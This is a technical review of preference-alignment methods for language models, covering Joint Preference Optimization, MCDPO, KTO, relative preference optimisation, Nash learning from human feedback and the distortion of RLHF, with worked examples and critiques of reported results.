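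### Weights that depend on the prompt

Users may not know what weights to choose. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Orchestrator*, give the example of someone who asks for advice on a sensitive political topic and would have to decide how to balance honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness. Their system predicts the weights from the prompt instead. For each preferred answer in a dataset, several reward models give it scores r₁ to r_K, and a softmax turns these into target weights:

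w_k = exp(r_k/τ) / (exp(r₁/τ) + … + exp(r_K/τ))

The parameter τ controls how uneven the weights are. A small network, the adapter, learns to predict the weights for a new prompt. If the preferred answer scores 2 on helpfulness and 0 on harmlessness, and τ is 1, the target weights are 0.88 and 0.12.

These targets have the same weakness as max-min. If the harmlessness model gave every answer 5 more points, its ranking of answers would not change, but the target weights would become 0.05 and 0.95. An answer may also score highly on an objective that mattered little for the prompt.

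Predicted weights still raised Qwen-2.5-7B's win rate on the Arena-Hard benchmark to 63.5%, from 44.2% with fixed equal weights. But fixed weights did unusually badly in this test, scoring below a model trained only to imitate good answers (48.5%), and a DPO variant with a single objective reached 62.0%. Liu and colleagues also tested a version that takes the weights as part of the prompt. The table gives average reward scores for a LLaMA-7B assistant, with equal weights on all three objectives.

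| Method | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Humour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on the weighted reward | 0.31 | 0.76 | −0.35 |
| Reward soups | 0.02 | 0.66 | 0.39 |
| Reward scores in the prompt, random weights in training | 0.03 | 1.31 | 0.65 |
| Weights in the prompt, predicted weights in training | 0.47 | 1.28 | 1.03 |

Liu and colleagues present a theorem to explain why predicted weights do better. It gives a lower bound on how far each approach falls short of the best policy, and the bound for predicted weights shrinks to zero as the amount of data grows. But a lower bound of zero allows a shortfall of any size, so the theorem doesn't show that the shortfall disappears.

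### Learning from the conflicting pairs

Some developers remove pairs on which the objectives disagree. *Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) shows, using text-to-image models, that this can waste useful information. If people prefer the first of two images overall but the second is more beautiful, standard DPO makes everything about the second image less likely, including its beauty.

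Their method, MCDPO, tells the model during training how the two images compare on each dimension. A vector γ contains 1 for each dimension on which the first image wins, −1 for each on which it loses and 0 for each tie. The loss for a pair is

−log σ(β log(π(y_w|x, γ)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x, γ)/π_ref(y_l|x)))

Training also uses each pair in reverse, with the loser as the target and every sign in γ flipped. In theory, the model's implicit reward under condition γ becomes Σ w_i γ_i r_i. If the winning image is less beautiful than the losing one, its condition includes "loses on beauty", and the model learns to prefer less beauty only under that condition. After training, a user can ask for a win on every dimension, and the system steers generation towards the "win" condition and away from the "lose" condition.

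Jang and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on five dimensions: the human choice and the scores of four automatic judges. All models in the table used the same number of pairs, 18% of the Pick-a-Pic dataset. Its figures are win rates against the original model, averaged over six automatic measures.

| Training | Pairs | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | Random | 66.7% |
| Standard DPO | Conflicting only | 59.0% |
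| Standard DPO | Without conflicts | 78.7% |
| MCDPO | Conflicting only | 77.0% |
| MCDPO | Random | 81.1% |

MCDPO trained only on conflicting pairs did better than standard DPO trained on random pairs. Filtering out conflicting pairs nearly matched MCDPO's full result but discarded 82% of the data. A developer might accept that loss with plenty of data, but could not with a small dataset. Merging separately trained DPO specialists did no better than standard DPO on random pairs.

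Some of MCDPO's lead over standard DPO comes from extra information. Four of the six measures are the same automatic judges that supplied MCDPO's training labels, while standard DPO saw only the human choice. On the two measures not used in training, MCDPO with conflicting pairs still beat standard DPO with random pairs, by 74.0% to 62.6% and by 74.3% to 68.1%. The comparison with filtered DPO is closer on these two measures, with full MCDPO scoring 82.9% and 76.7% and filtered DPO scoring 79.2% and 76.6%. No people judged the final images, and language models may respond differently to this training.

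Conditioning doesn't make the dimensions independent. When Jang and colleagues asked only for beauty, the win rate rose to 95.8% for beauty but fell to 49.3% for matching the prompt. They recovered most of the match to the prompt by asking for a tie on beauty during the first 25 steps of generation, when the layout forms, and for a win during the last 25, when the details appear. This remedy has no obvious equivalent for language models, because they generate text word by word.

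The method also needs labels for every dimension, which becomes expensive if people provide them. In *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment*, Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) treat each pair-objective combination as a separate question. They ask annotators only the questions whose answers should teach the policy most about each objective, and keep conflicting answers as training data.

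### Who settles the remaining conflict

RACO and MCDPO resolve conflicts that arise from how training combines its signals. A summary can be both better and shorter, and an image both beautiful and accurate, so it makes sense to look for updates that improve both qualities. But when two people want opposite answers to the same prompt, somebody has to choose between them, and the methods differ in who chooses and when.

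| Method | Who sets the balance | When |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted rewards, MODPO, RACO | The developer | Before training |
| Averaging personal rewards | The developer, by choosing each person's weight | Before training |
| Max-min training | The rule, using the groups' estimated rewards | During training |
| Preference Orchestrator | The adapter, if the user gives no weights | For each prompt |
| Mixed specialists, policies that take weights as input | The user or the developer | After training |
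| MCDPO | The user, by choosing which dimensions should win | For each image |

Letting users set the balance between rewards works well for length or humour but, as the previous section explained, not for answers that could harm other people. A developer could fix the weight on harmlessness and let users adjust the rest, but this is weaker than prohibiting harmful answers, because a large enough gain in helpfulness still outweighs the harm in a weighted sum.

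## Joint Preference Optimization: comparing answers to different prompts

The methods for combining rewards all start from conditional comparisons, which are choices between two answers to the same prompt. In a joint comparison, a person sees two different prompts, each with one answer, and picks the answer that serves its own prompt better. Joint Preference Optimization (JPO) trains a policy on these choices. "Joint" refers to the prompt and its answer, which the method treats as a unit, not to several groups or objectives.

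### The constant that conditional comparisons leave free

Conditional comparisons don't put answers to different prompts on a common scale, because adding any function of the prompt, c(x), to the reward r(x, y) doesn't change the logistic loss. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proves this and warns against reading a raw score as an absolute measure of value.

The constant c(x) doesn't affect what a policy should answer, because it multiplies exp(r/β) by the same factor for every answer to a prompt, and Z(x) divides that factor out. But the constant matters when a developer ranks answers to different prompts, for example to keep the best 30% of a dataset for further training.

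*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) measured how much the constant matters in practice. It scored 1,512 answers to 378 prompts with six reward models and kept the top 30% under each model. Human raters had given the selected answers an average of 3.20 to 3.33 for helpfulness on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. It then subtracted from each score the average score of twelve other answers to the same prompt. This didn't change the order within any prompt, but the answers selected this way had average ratings 0.07 to 0.33 points lower.

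The models' learned constants were therefore informative. The two largest losses came from models trained only on comparisons, even though their training objective did not reward getting the constants right. Presumably the information comes from the shared parameters, which tend to give similar answers similar scores whatever the prompt.

A developer can also train a reward model to learn the constant directly. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained a small reward model to match each prompt's average rating, it selected answers rated 0.12 points higher than those selected by a model trained without the averages. The model trained without them was slightly better at ranking answers to the same prompt, putting 76.1% of pairs in the right order against 75.3%. *WildReward* (2026) takes its scale from four ordered grades of user feedback in real conversations. The answers it selected in the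 *Poolwise* test averaged 3.24, within the range of the other six models. Joint comparisons could also determine the constant, using choices instead of grades.

### Two rejected answers, compared with each other

JPO comes from Bansal, Suvarna and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges*. They illustrate the idea with two prompts and four answers, shortened here:

| Prompt | Preferred answer | Rejected answer |
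|---|---|---|
| Why is my dog scratching if he has no fleas? | Fleas are the likeliest cause, but there are others, so see a vet | Maybe his skin is dry, so try a good bath |
| Do you have any good chili recipes? | I can suggest some ideas. What kind do you want to make? | I'm afraid not, I have no experience in cooking |

Conditional comparisons record the bath answer and the cooking refusal only as losers. When annotators compared the two directly, they preferred the bath answer because, unlike the refusal, it answers its question.

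This choice also gives information about c(x). If a reward model scored the bath at 0 and the refusal at 5, the joint comparison would add a loss of 5.0, and training would pull the two prompts' scores towards each other. Putting n prompts on one scale takes at least n − 1 joint comparisons to connect them all. In practice it takes many more because raters make errors.

Joint comparisons need only one answer per prompt. Bansal and colleagues suggest that this would help with languages such as Kalamang, where it is hard to find several answers to one prompt. Using one answer per prompt also lets a developer collect many more preferences from existing text. With 11,800 prompts and one answer to each, there are about 70 million possible joint comparisons, so the developer has to decide which ones are worth paying for.

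### Deriving the loss

Bansal and colleagues state their loss directly, but it also follows from the steps that lead to DPO. Treat the policy as a distribution π(x, y) over whole prompt-and-answer pairs, and maximise the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from π_ref(x, y). The best policy is then

π(x, y) = π_ref(x, y) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z

DPO has a separate normaliser Z(x) for each prompt. Here there is one Z, summed over all prompts and all answers. Solving for the reward gives

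r(x, y) = β log(π(x, y)/π_ref(x, y)) + β log Z

Subtracting one pair's reward from another's removes Z even if the prompts differ. Putting the difference into the Bradley–Terry formula gives the JPO loss:

−log σ(β log(π(x_w, y_w)/π_ref(x_w, y_w)) − β log(π(x_l, y_l)/π_ref(x_l, y_l)))

A language model assigns a probability to the text of a prompt as well as to an answer, so π(x, y) = π(x) · π(y|x). Each log-ratio therefore splits into an answer term and a prompt term:

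log(π(x, y)/π_ref(x, y)) = log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + log(π(x)/π_ref(x))

If the two prompts are the same, their prompt terms cancel and the loss reduces to the DPO loss. A developer can therefore train on conditional and joint comparisons together.

Bansal and colleagues' printed equation omits the minus sign, so minimising it as written would make the rejected pair more probable. Their DPO formula omits it too, so this looks like a typo, and the results show that training must have used the correct sign.

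Here is one joint comparison with β = 0.1:

| Pair | Answer term | Prompt term | Sum | Sum times β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| Rejected | −1 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −0.15 |

The margin is 0.25 − (−0.15) = 0.4, so the loss is −log σ(0.4) = 0.513. With the answer terms alone, the margin would be 0.3 and the loss 0.554.

A quarter of the margin in this example comes from the prompts. Training can lower the loss by making the chosen prompt more probable, which doesn't directly help users, since they write the prompts themselves. The effect could be large for summaries, because a Reddit post has many more words than its summary and log-probability adds up over words. Bansal and colleagues report no ablation that removes the prompt term.

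In theory, the prompt term absorbs the constant c(x). Summing the best joint policy over all answers to a prompt gives π(x)/π_ref(x) = Z(x)/Z, so prompts that tend to receive good answers become more probable. Dividing the joint policy by π(x) then gives the same best policy π(y|x) that RLHF and DPO aim for. So if one reward function explains both kinds of comparison, JPO and DPO should learn the same policy with unlimited data and a flexible enough model. Any advantage of JPO has to come from what the model learns from joint comparisons when data are limited.

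### What the annotators chose

Bansal and colleagues used Reddit TL;DR and the helpfulness part of Anthropic's data. For each prompt, they picked one of its two answers at random and paired it with an answer to another prompt. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, labelled about 50,000 conditional and joint comparisons for $100. It judged each comparison in both orders, and the researchers recorded a tie if its choice changed. They also paid crowdworkers $720 to judge 2,000 comparisons, with two people judging each one.

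When both answers in a joint comparison had won their conditional comparisons, or both had lost, annotators still preferred one of them in 71% of cases and called the rest ties. When one answer had won and the other had lost, annotators preferred the previous winner a little over half the time, preferred the previous loser 19% of the time, and called 28% ties. These figures average human and ChatGPT labels over both datasets.

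Reversals would occur even if each answer had a fixed score, though Bansal and colleagues take them as evidence that preferences depend on the context of the comparison. Suppose two prompts have two answers each, quality varies at random, and everyone ranks answers by quality alone. The loser on one prompt will then beat the winner on the other when the loser's prompt has the two best of the four answers, which happens one time in six, or 17%. The observed share is 26% excluding ties, and rater error and differences in difficulty between prompts could account for the rest.

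The 71% shows that annotators were willing to choose, but not that they would choose alike. For that we need the rates of agreement:

| Comparison | Summaries, two people | Summaries, person and ChatGPT | Helpful answers, two people | Helpful answers, person and ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 69% | 63% | 70.1% | 72% |
| Joint | 62% | 60% | 68.8% | 71% |

The paper's text gives human agreement on joint comparisons as 68%, but the two figures in its table average 65.4%, about 4 points below the average for conditional comparisons. Most of the drop comes from summaries, perhaps because a rater must read two Reddit posts instead of one. Even so, people clearly share a standard across prompts, because random choices would agree only about a third of the time if ties count as a third option and 29% of judgements are ties.

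Some prompts are too different for their answers to be compared sensibly. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a request for a fried rice recipe and a request for help stealing a neighbour's wifi. One asks for something useful and the other for something harmful, so annotators' choices may depend only on whether they care more about helpfulness or harmlessness. The researchers suggest comparing answers only when their prompts are similar enough.

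### Training Mistral-7B

To test JPO, Bansal and colleagues first fine-tuned the open-weight model Mistral-7B on answers from each dataset. They then trained it further with DPO, JPO or Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from answers labelled good or bad. JPO used the conditional comparisons and a similar number of joint ones, all labelled by ChatGPT. ChatGPT also compared the trained models' answers to 500 new prompts with the reference answers in the datasets. The table gives win rates averaged over three training runs and three sampling temperatures, which control how random the answers are.

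| Training | Summaries | Helpful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 43.8% | 57.4% |
| DPO | 67.7% | 71.7% |
| KTO | 71.4% | 71.5% |
| JPO | 72.9% | 75.0% |

JPO beat DPO by 5.2 points on summaries and 3.3 points on helpful answers, but it was trained on about twice as many comparisons. On summaries, JPO still led by 4.2 points, scoring 71.9%, when it used an equal mix of joint and conditional comparisons with the same total as DPO. Joint comparisons alone gave 71.7%. Increasing the number of joint comparisons from 4,000 to 9,000 also changed the score by less than a point. The extra data therefore explain little of the lead on summaries. There was no equal-data test for helpful answers, so the 3.3-point lead could partly reflect the larger dataset.

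JPO's lead over KTO on summaries is much less secure, at 1.5 points for the full model and half a point for the equal-data version. With 500 test prompts, the choice of prompts alone makes a win rate near 70% uncertain by about 4 points either way. Testing every method on the same prompts reduces the uncertainty in the difference, but a half-point lead could easily be due to chance.

ChatGPT both labelled the training data and judged the trained models' answers, which limits what the win rates show. They measure how well the policies match ChatGPT's preferences, and people agreed with ChatGPT on only 60% to 72% of comparisons. No people rated the trained models' answers. DPO also learned from ChatGPT's labels, so this setup doesn't obviously favour JPO when both have equal data. The crowdworkers in the annotation study came mostly from the United States and Canada.

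Bansal and colleagues first presented the method at a 2024 workshop under the name DOVE. When they published the paper in *Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics* in July 2025, the main results were the same and the minus sign was still missing. There appears to be no independent replication from 2025 or 2026. The closest evidence comes from other methods that use answers to different prompts.

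### Good and bad answers without pairs

KTO takes its name from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people weigh gains and losses against a reference point. *KTO* (2024) applies the idea to single answers that someone has marked desirable or undesirable, such as with a thumbs up or down. Write ρ for an answer's log-ratio, log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the loss as

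λ_D · (1 − σ(β(ρ − z₀))) for a desirable answer

λ_U · (1 − σ(β(z₀ − ρ))) for an undesirable answer

The baseline z₀ is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model, and λ_D and λ_U weight the losses on desirable and undesirable answers. If z₀ is 1, both weights are 1 and β is 0.1, a desirable answer with ρ = 2 has a loss of 0.475, and an undesirable one with ρ = −1 has a loss of 0.450. Training raises ρ further above the baseline for the desirable answer and lowers it further below the baseline for the undesirable one.

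The version of KTO described in *Relative Preference Optimization* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses an average over prompts as its baseline. Answers to different prompts are therefore measured against the same threshold, which implicitly compares them. But KTO cannot use a preference between two bad answers. It would mark both the bath and the cooking refusal as undesirable, and Bansal and colleagues cite this lost information as a reason to collect joint comparisons.

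KTO's performance relative to DPO varies with the set-up. Yin and colleagues trained several models on Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data, and KTO scored higher than DPO with LLaMA2-13B (71.5% to 63.3%) but lower with Mistral-7B (61.1% to 72.3%). On the helpfulness part of the same data, Bansal and colleagues found the two methods almost equal with Mistral-7B. A lead of a point or two over KTO in one experiment is therefore weak evidence about the methods in general.

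### Borrowing a loser from a related prompt

Relative preference optimisation (RPO), from Yin and colleagues, contrasts answers to different prompts without asking anyone to compare them. Suppose one prompt asks how photosynthesis works and another asks why sunlight matters for plant growth. RPO trains the model to favour the winning answer to the first prompt over the losing answers to both prompts.

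For each winner in a training batch, the method does the following:

1. Take the losing answer to every prompt in the batch, including the winner's own.
2. Measure the distance d between the two prompts with a separate language model that turns sentences into vectors.
3. Give the comparison a weight proportional to exp(−d/τ), so that similar prompts count more, and scale the weights to add up to 1.
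4. Multiply the difference between the two answers' log-ratios by β and by this weight, and apply the logistic loss.

With τ = 0.5, a batch of eight prompts and a distance of 1 between unrelated prompts, the losing answer to the same prompt as the winner would get 51% of the weight, and each of the other seven losing answers would get 7%.

Yin and colleagues compared several ways of setting the weights, using Mistral-7B on Anthropic's data. They used GPT-4 to judge the model's answers against the preferred ones in the dataset.

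| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| DPO | 72.3% |
| RPO, equal weights | 68.4% |
| RPO, 80% of the weight on the winner's own prompt | 69.9% |
| RPO, weights based on similarity | 78.5% |
| RPO, weights based on similarity, pairs split up and shuffled | 75.0% |

The win rates are consistent with a test of 256 or 512 prompts, which would make each one uncertain by 4 to 6 points. Similarity weights beat equal weights convincingly, but the gap between equal weights and DPO may be due to chance. RPO's lead over DPO was also much smaller on summaries, at 50.0% to 48.8%.

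The annotation results for JPO suggest why equal weights work badly. RPO assumes that the winning answer to one prompt is better than the losing answer to any other. When annotators compared such answers for randomly matched prompts, they preferred the winner only a little more than half the time and the loser in 19% of cases. The assumption is presumably safer for closely related prompts.

The two prompts' normalisers also no longer cancel, so the true difference in reward includes β log Z(x_w) − β log Z(x_l), which RPO treats as zero. Yin and colleagues argue that similar prompts should have similar normalisers and that small weights limit the error for dissimilar ones, but they list the assumption as a limitation. JPO's prompt term supplies exactly this missing difference for the best joint policy, where β log(π(x)/π_ref(x)) equals β log Z(x) minus a constant that is the same for every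 prompt.

Bansal and colleagues did not include RPO among their baselines, so there is no direct test of whether new joint labels are worth their cost. In one experiment they used a shortcut similar to RPO's. They matched winners in the UltraFeedback dataset with losers on other prompts, assumed that the winners were better, and trained with the JPO loss. The resulting model scored 1.8 points higher than DPO on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of general instructions. They tried three learning rates for JPO but used an existing recipe for DPO, which may have helped JPO slightly. The result is some evidence about the loss function, but not about the value of asking people to compare answers to different prompts.

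Related prompts can also produce ordinary conditional comparisons. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following*, change one requirement in an instruction and use code to check answers to both versions. If the original asks for exactly three bullet points and the new version for exactly five, an answer with five loses on the first prompt and wins on the second. Each comparison is between answers to the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels as usual.

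They trained Qwen2.5-7B with DPO on 12,000 such comparisons. Its average accuracy on four tests of instruction following rose from 52.8% to 62.4%, while the best of three other ways of building comparisons reached 55.5%. This method works for requirements that a program can check, but it wouldn't show whether the dog answer is better than the chili answer.

### Joint comparisons for reward models

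A reward model can learn from joint comparisons more simply than a policy can, because it doesn't need to assign probabilities to prompts. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, point out that the Bradley–Terry formula doesn't require the two answers to share a prompt. They argue that comparing across prompts should produce more accurate labels.

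They observe that raters make fewer mistakes when one answer is much better than the other. Two answers from the same model to one prompt are often about equally good. Answers to different prompts tend to differ more in quality, because average quality also varies by prompt.

Suppose a rater picks the better answer with probability σ(κ|Δ|), where Δ is the difference in reward and κ is the rater's consistency. Let rewards for one prompt follow a normal distribution with variance s². If κ²s² = 1, the rater labels 67.5% of conditional comparisons correctly. If the average reward also varies across prompts with variance s², the difference between answers to two random prompts has variance 4s² instead of 2s², and the share of correct labels rises to 72.5%.

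Sun and colleagues prove that joint comparisons are at least as accurate as conditional ones if the rewards for each prompt have a symmetric, single-peaked distribution, these distributions differ only in centre and width, and accuracy rises more slowly as the difference in reward grows. The proof also assumes that a given difference in reward is equally easy to see within a prompt and between prompts. People in the JPO study agreed less on joint comparisons, which casts some doubt on this assumption. Joint labels may also be less useful even if they are more accurate. In the example, half of the variance in a joint comparison comes from the prompts, and a policy doesn't need to know which prompt gets better answers.

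Joint comparisons nevertheless did better in experiments. Sun and colleagues used Anthropic's helpful and harmless data and answers from six language models, three of them fine-tuned versions of the others. An existing reward model labelled 40,000 pairs, with random errors added. The researchers trained new reward models on these labels and used each one to pick the best of many answers to a test prompt. The models trained on joint comparisons generally picked answers that the existing reward model scored higher.

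Joint comparisons helped more when the answers to each prompt were similar. In one test, the researchers used the two middle-ranked answers of ten. The new reward models often learned almost nothing from conditional comparisons, and joint comparisons helped greatly. In another test, they used the best and worst of ten, and joint comparisons made little difference. Randomly chosen answers were nearly as similar as the two middle ones, so ordinary datasets may be closer to the first test. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) likewise reports that joint comparisons made learning more efficient in most cases, particularly when an algorithm selected the most uncertain pairs.

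This supports the idea behind JPO more than the method itself. The simulated rater in Sun and colleagues' experiments gave every answer a single score, so it could easily compare answers to different prompts. Human raters have to read more text and decide what it means for a recipe to be better than advice about a dog. If a developer's main problem is that answers to the same prompt are too alike, generating more varied answers would also help.

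### Disagreement between people

Nobody has tested JPO on groups of users who disagree, and its main experiments could not have done so because ChatGPT supplied all the training labels. The loss also doesn't account for who made each choice, so if raters disagree, JPO will merge their preferences much as DPO does, except that it will also use comparisons between answers to different prompts.

That difference could matter, because comparing an answer with a wider range of others can show how strongly people feel about it. In the earlier Pell Grant example, the advice is worth −1 unit to the well-off 80% of students and 20 units to the poorer 20%, and it wins only 20% of conditional comparisons. Suppose the alternative is worth 0 to everyone, and students compare both answers with answers to other prompts, whose worth to every student is spread evenly between −20 and 20.

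| Answer | Wins for well-off students | Wins for poorer students | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant advice | 47.5% | 100% | 58% |
| Alternative | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Joint comparisons alone would rank the grant advice first, which matches the order by average worth. Comparing each answer with answers to other prompts reflects how strong a preference is, so each poorer student's strong preference produces many extra wins. But if half of the comparisons were conditional, as in the main JPO experiments, the alternative would win 65% of its comparisons overall and the advice 39%, and the order would reverse again.

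The example also requires the students to say which answer is worth more to them, whereas in the JPO study Bansal and colleagues asked which answer was more accurate, coherent and harmless for its own prompt. A well-off rater and a poorer one could give the same answer to the second question and still need different advice.

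## Learning from comparisons without a reward score

JPO changes which answers people compare, but like DPO it assumes that every answer has a score and that higher-scoring answers win more often. When people disagree, their combined choices can contradict this. Suppose three groups of users rank three answers to a prompt:

| Share of users | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | A | B | C |
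| 35% | B | C | A |
| 25% | C | A | B |

A beats B with 65% of the votes, B beats C with 75%, and C beats A with 60%. No set of scores can reproduce these majorities, because A would have to score above B, B above C, and C above A. Each user's ranking is consistent, and the contradiction appears only when we combine the rankings. Voting theorists call this a Condorcet cycle.

A reward model trained on these choices would rank B first, because B has the highest Borda count (55%, against 52.5% for A and 42.5% for C). With a weak penalty for diverging from the reference model, the policy would write B almost every time, although 65% of users prefer A to B. If the three groups were equally large, all the scores would tie. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues point out in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) that small chance variations in training would then push one score slightly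 above the others, and the policy would favour that answer for no good reason.

It is unclear how often real preferences form cycles. If each person in a large crowd ranked three answers at random, the majority preferences would form a cycle about 9% of the time, and the chance rises with the number of answers. People who share some standards should produce fewer cycles.

### A game between two policies

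*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) replaces the reward model with a preference model, which takes a prompt and two answers together and predicts the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first answer. These predictions don't have to follow from scores for individual answers, so the model can represent a cycle in which A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A.

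The next step is a game in which two policies answer the same prompt and each tries to write the answer that people prefer. The developer looks for the policy that does best against its toughest opponent:

max over π of [min over π′ of P(π beats π′)]

No policy can guarantee a win rate above 50%, because the opponent could use the same policy. A policy that guarantees 50% is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that if both players use it, neither can gain by switching.

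We can find the equilibrium of the example by hand. Let p_A, p_B and p_C be the probabilities with which the policy writes each answer, and count a win as +1 and a loss as −1. C then has an average margin of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 over A, A has 0.3 over B, and B has 0.5 over C. The policy must not lose on average to any of the three answers, and here it can manage that only by breaking even against each one:

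- Against A: 0.2 p_C − 0.3 p_B = 0
- Against B: 0.3 p_A − 0.5 p_C = 0
- Against C: 0.5 p_B − 0.2 p_A = 0

So p_C is 1.5 times p_B, and p_A is 2.5 times p_B. Since the probabilities add up to 1, A gets 50%, B gets 20% and C gets 30%. B, which the reward model scores highest, gets the least. In any cycle of three, each answer's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. With equal groups, each answer gets a third, and small changes in group size shift these probabilities only slightly. Munos and colleagues contrast this with a reward model, whose top-scoring answer can switch abruptly.

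Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that this equilibrium is a voting rule called maximal lotteries, which Germain Kreweras proposed in 1965 and Peter Fishburn developed in 1984. A lottery here gives each answer a probability of being drawn. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) shows that if one answer beats every other by majority, the only equilibrium is to write that answer every time.

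The rule also resists some of the effects that the candidate pool has on a reward model. In an example by Maura-Rivero and colleagues, two of five people rank red first, green second and blue third, while the other three rank blue first, red second and green third. Red has the highest Borda count, but if we remove green, blue does. The maximal lottery picks blue both times. Exact duplicates of an answer don't affect the lottery either, though Halpern and colleagues warn that near-duplicates can, no matter how similar they are.

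However, Nash learning does nothing to protect minorities. With two answers and no penalty, the policy always gives the answer the majority prefers, even if that majority is only 51%. In the Pell Grant example, 80% of students prefer other content, so the policy would never mention the grant.

### Training towards the equilibrium

Language models need a penalty for leaving the reference model here too, so Munos and colleagues subtract one from each player's payoff. Against a fixed opponent, the problem is then ordinary RLHF with the win rate as the reward. At the equilibrium the policy is the best reply to itself:

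π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(P(y beats π | x)/β)

With β = 0.1, an answer that beats the policy 60% of the time gets 2.7 times as much extra weight as one that wins 50% of the time. Munos and colleagues prove that there is exactly one such policy. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) shows that if the payoff were the difference between two scores instead of a probability, the equilibrium would be the RLHF policy. The two methods should therefore differ most where scores describe the preferences badly.

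A simple training method is to have the policy play against its latest version, but a cycle in the preferences can keep it from settling. If it mostly writes B, the best reply is A, the best reply to A is C, and the best reply to C is B again. For many algorithms, theory guarantees only that the average of all the versions approaches the equilibrium, which is awkward with language models because a developer would have to store many of them. Cai and colleagues list several newer methods, including INPO and COMAL, whose final version converges.

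Munos and colleagues' Nash-MD also has this property, at least when training can set the probability of each answer freely. The policy's opponent is a geometric mixture of the policy and the reference model, which keeps the opponent from moving too far in one step. For each prompt, the policy and the opponent each generate an answer, and the reward is the preference model's estimate of the probability that the policy's answer wins.

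### How much average utility comparisons can cost

A policy that wins comparisons is not necessarily useful. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures the difference by adapting a concept from voting theory called distortion. The paper assumes that each person assigns each answer y a utility u(y) between 0 and 1, and prefers y to z with probability σ(κ(u(y) − u(z))), where κ again measures how sharply choices follow utilities. A method's distortion is the highest average utility that any permitted policy could achieve, divided by the average utility of the policy the method produces. This ratio is calculated for the worst case over all possible populations, assuming unlimited data. A distortion of 1 would be perfect.

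If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(κ/2) · (1 + e^(−κ)) / (1 − e^(−κ))

The bound is 1.08 for κ = 1 and 2.53 for κ = 5. Gölz and colleagues suggest a κ of about 4.6, at which a person picks the worst possible answer over the best one 1% of the time. The bound is then 2.34.

The loss comes from the curvature of σ. Take κ = 5 and a large number of answers, one of which is special:

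| Group | Share | Worth of the special answer | Worth of every other answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiasts | 2.47% | 1 | 0 |
| Everyone else | 97.53% | 0 | 0.01 |

Enthusiasts pick the special answer 99.3% of the time, and everyone else picks it 48.75% of the time. Overall it wins exactly half of its comparisons, as does every other answer, so the data look random. The special answer has an average worth of 0.0247, which is 2.53 times the average of 0.0098 for the rest. But no method can identify the special answer from these data, and with enough candidates a guess will almost always be wrong.

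For small differences in utility, the probability of a choice, σ, rises at a rate of κ/4, or 1.25 per unit of utility. Over the full range of differences from 0 to 1, the average rate is 0.49. Weak preferences therefore count 2.53 times as much per unit as the strongest ones, which equals the bound.

Linking several choices by the same person could help here too, but Gölz and colleagues prove that the bound still holds for any method that rarely picks an answer that loses a majority vote against every alternative. To do better, a method would sometimes have to favour such an answer, as it would for the Pell Grant.

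### Why Nash learning reaches the bound

Nash learning achieves the lowest distortion that anonymous comparisons allow. The proof needs just one inequality. If a person values two answers at u and v, the chance that they pick the first is at most

½ + κ(u/4 − ℓv), where ℓ = (σ(κ) − ½)/κ

When u is larger than v, this follows because σ never rises faster than it does at zero. When u is smaller, it follows because σ curves, so the first answer's disadvantage is at least as large as a straight line across the whole range would give.

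The Nash policy wins at least half the time against every permitted opponent, including the policy with the highest average utility. Averaging the inequality over people and answers gives

½ ≤ ½ + κ(U_Nash/4 − ℓ · U_best)

where U_Nash and U_best are the two policies' average utilities. So U_best is at most 1/(4ℓ) times U_Nash, and 1/(4ℓ) is the lower bound again. The argument works for any reference model and any limit on the KL divergence from it, as long as the opponent has the same limit. It also doesn't depend on how the developer chose the pairs.

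RLHF and DPO, which have the same distortion in this analysis, do worse:

| Setting | Nash learning, κ = 5 | RLHF and DPO |
|---|---|---|
| No limit on leaving the reference model | 2.53 | More than 2.53 but at most 6.4 for κ = 5 |
| Policy must stay near the reference model | 2.53 | Can grow exponentially with κ |
| Same limit, and the two answers in a pair are not chosen independently | 2.53 | Can be arbitrarily large |

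### How the reference model makes scores misleading

A reward model may rank the best answer correctly and still be wrong about the others. This does little harm if the policy is free to write the best answer, but a limit on the KL divergence can put that answer out of reach. Gölz and colleagues prove the exponential result with an example of this kind. With κ = 5 and numbers filled in, it looks like this:

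| Answer | Worth to 97.5% of users | Worth to 2.5% of users | Average worth | Win rate against c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.2 | 0 | 0.195 | 3.0% |
| b | 0 | 1 | 0.025 | 3.1% |
| c | 1 | 0 | 0.975 | – |

If c appears 1,000 times as often as a or b in the comparison data, the scores of a and b depend almost entirely on how often each is chosen over c. Against c, b is chosen slightly more often than a, because the few people who strongly prefer b nearly always pick it. The reward model therefore ranks c first, b second and a third.

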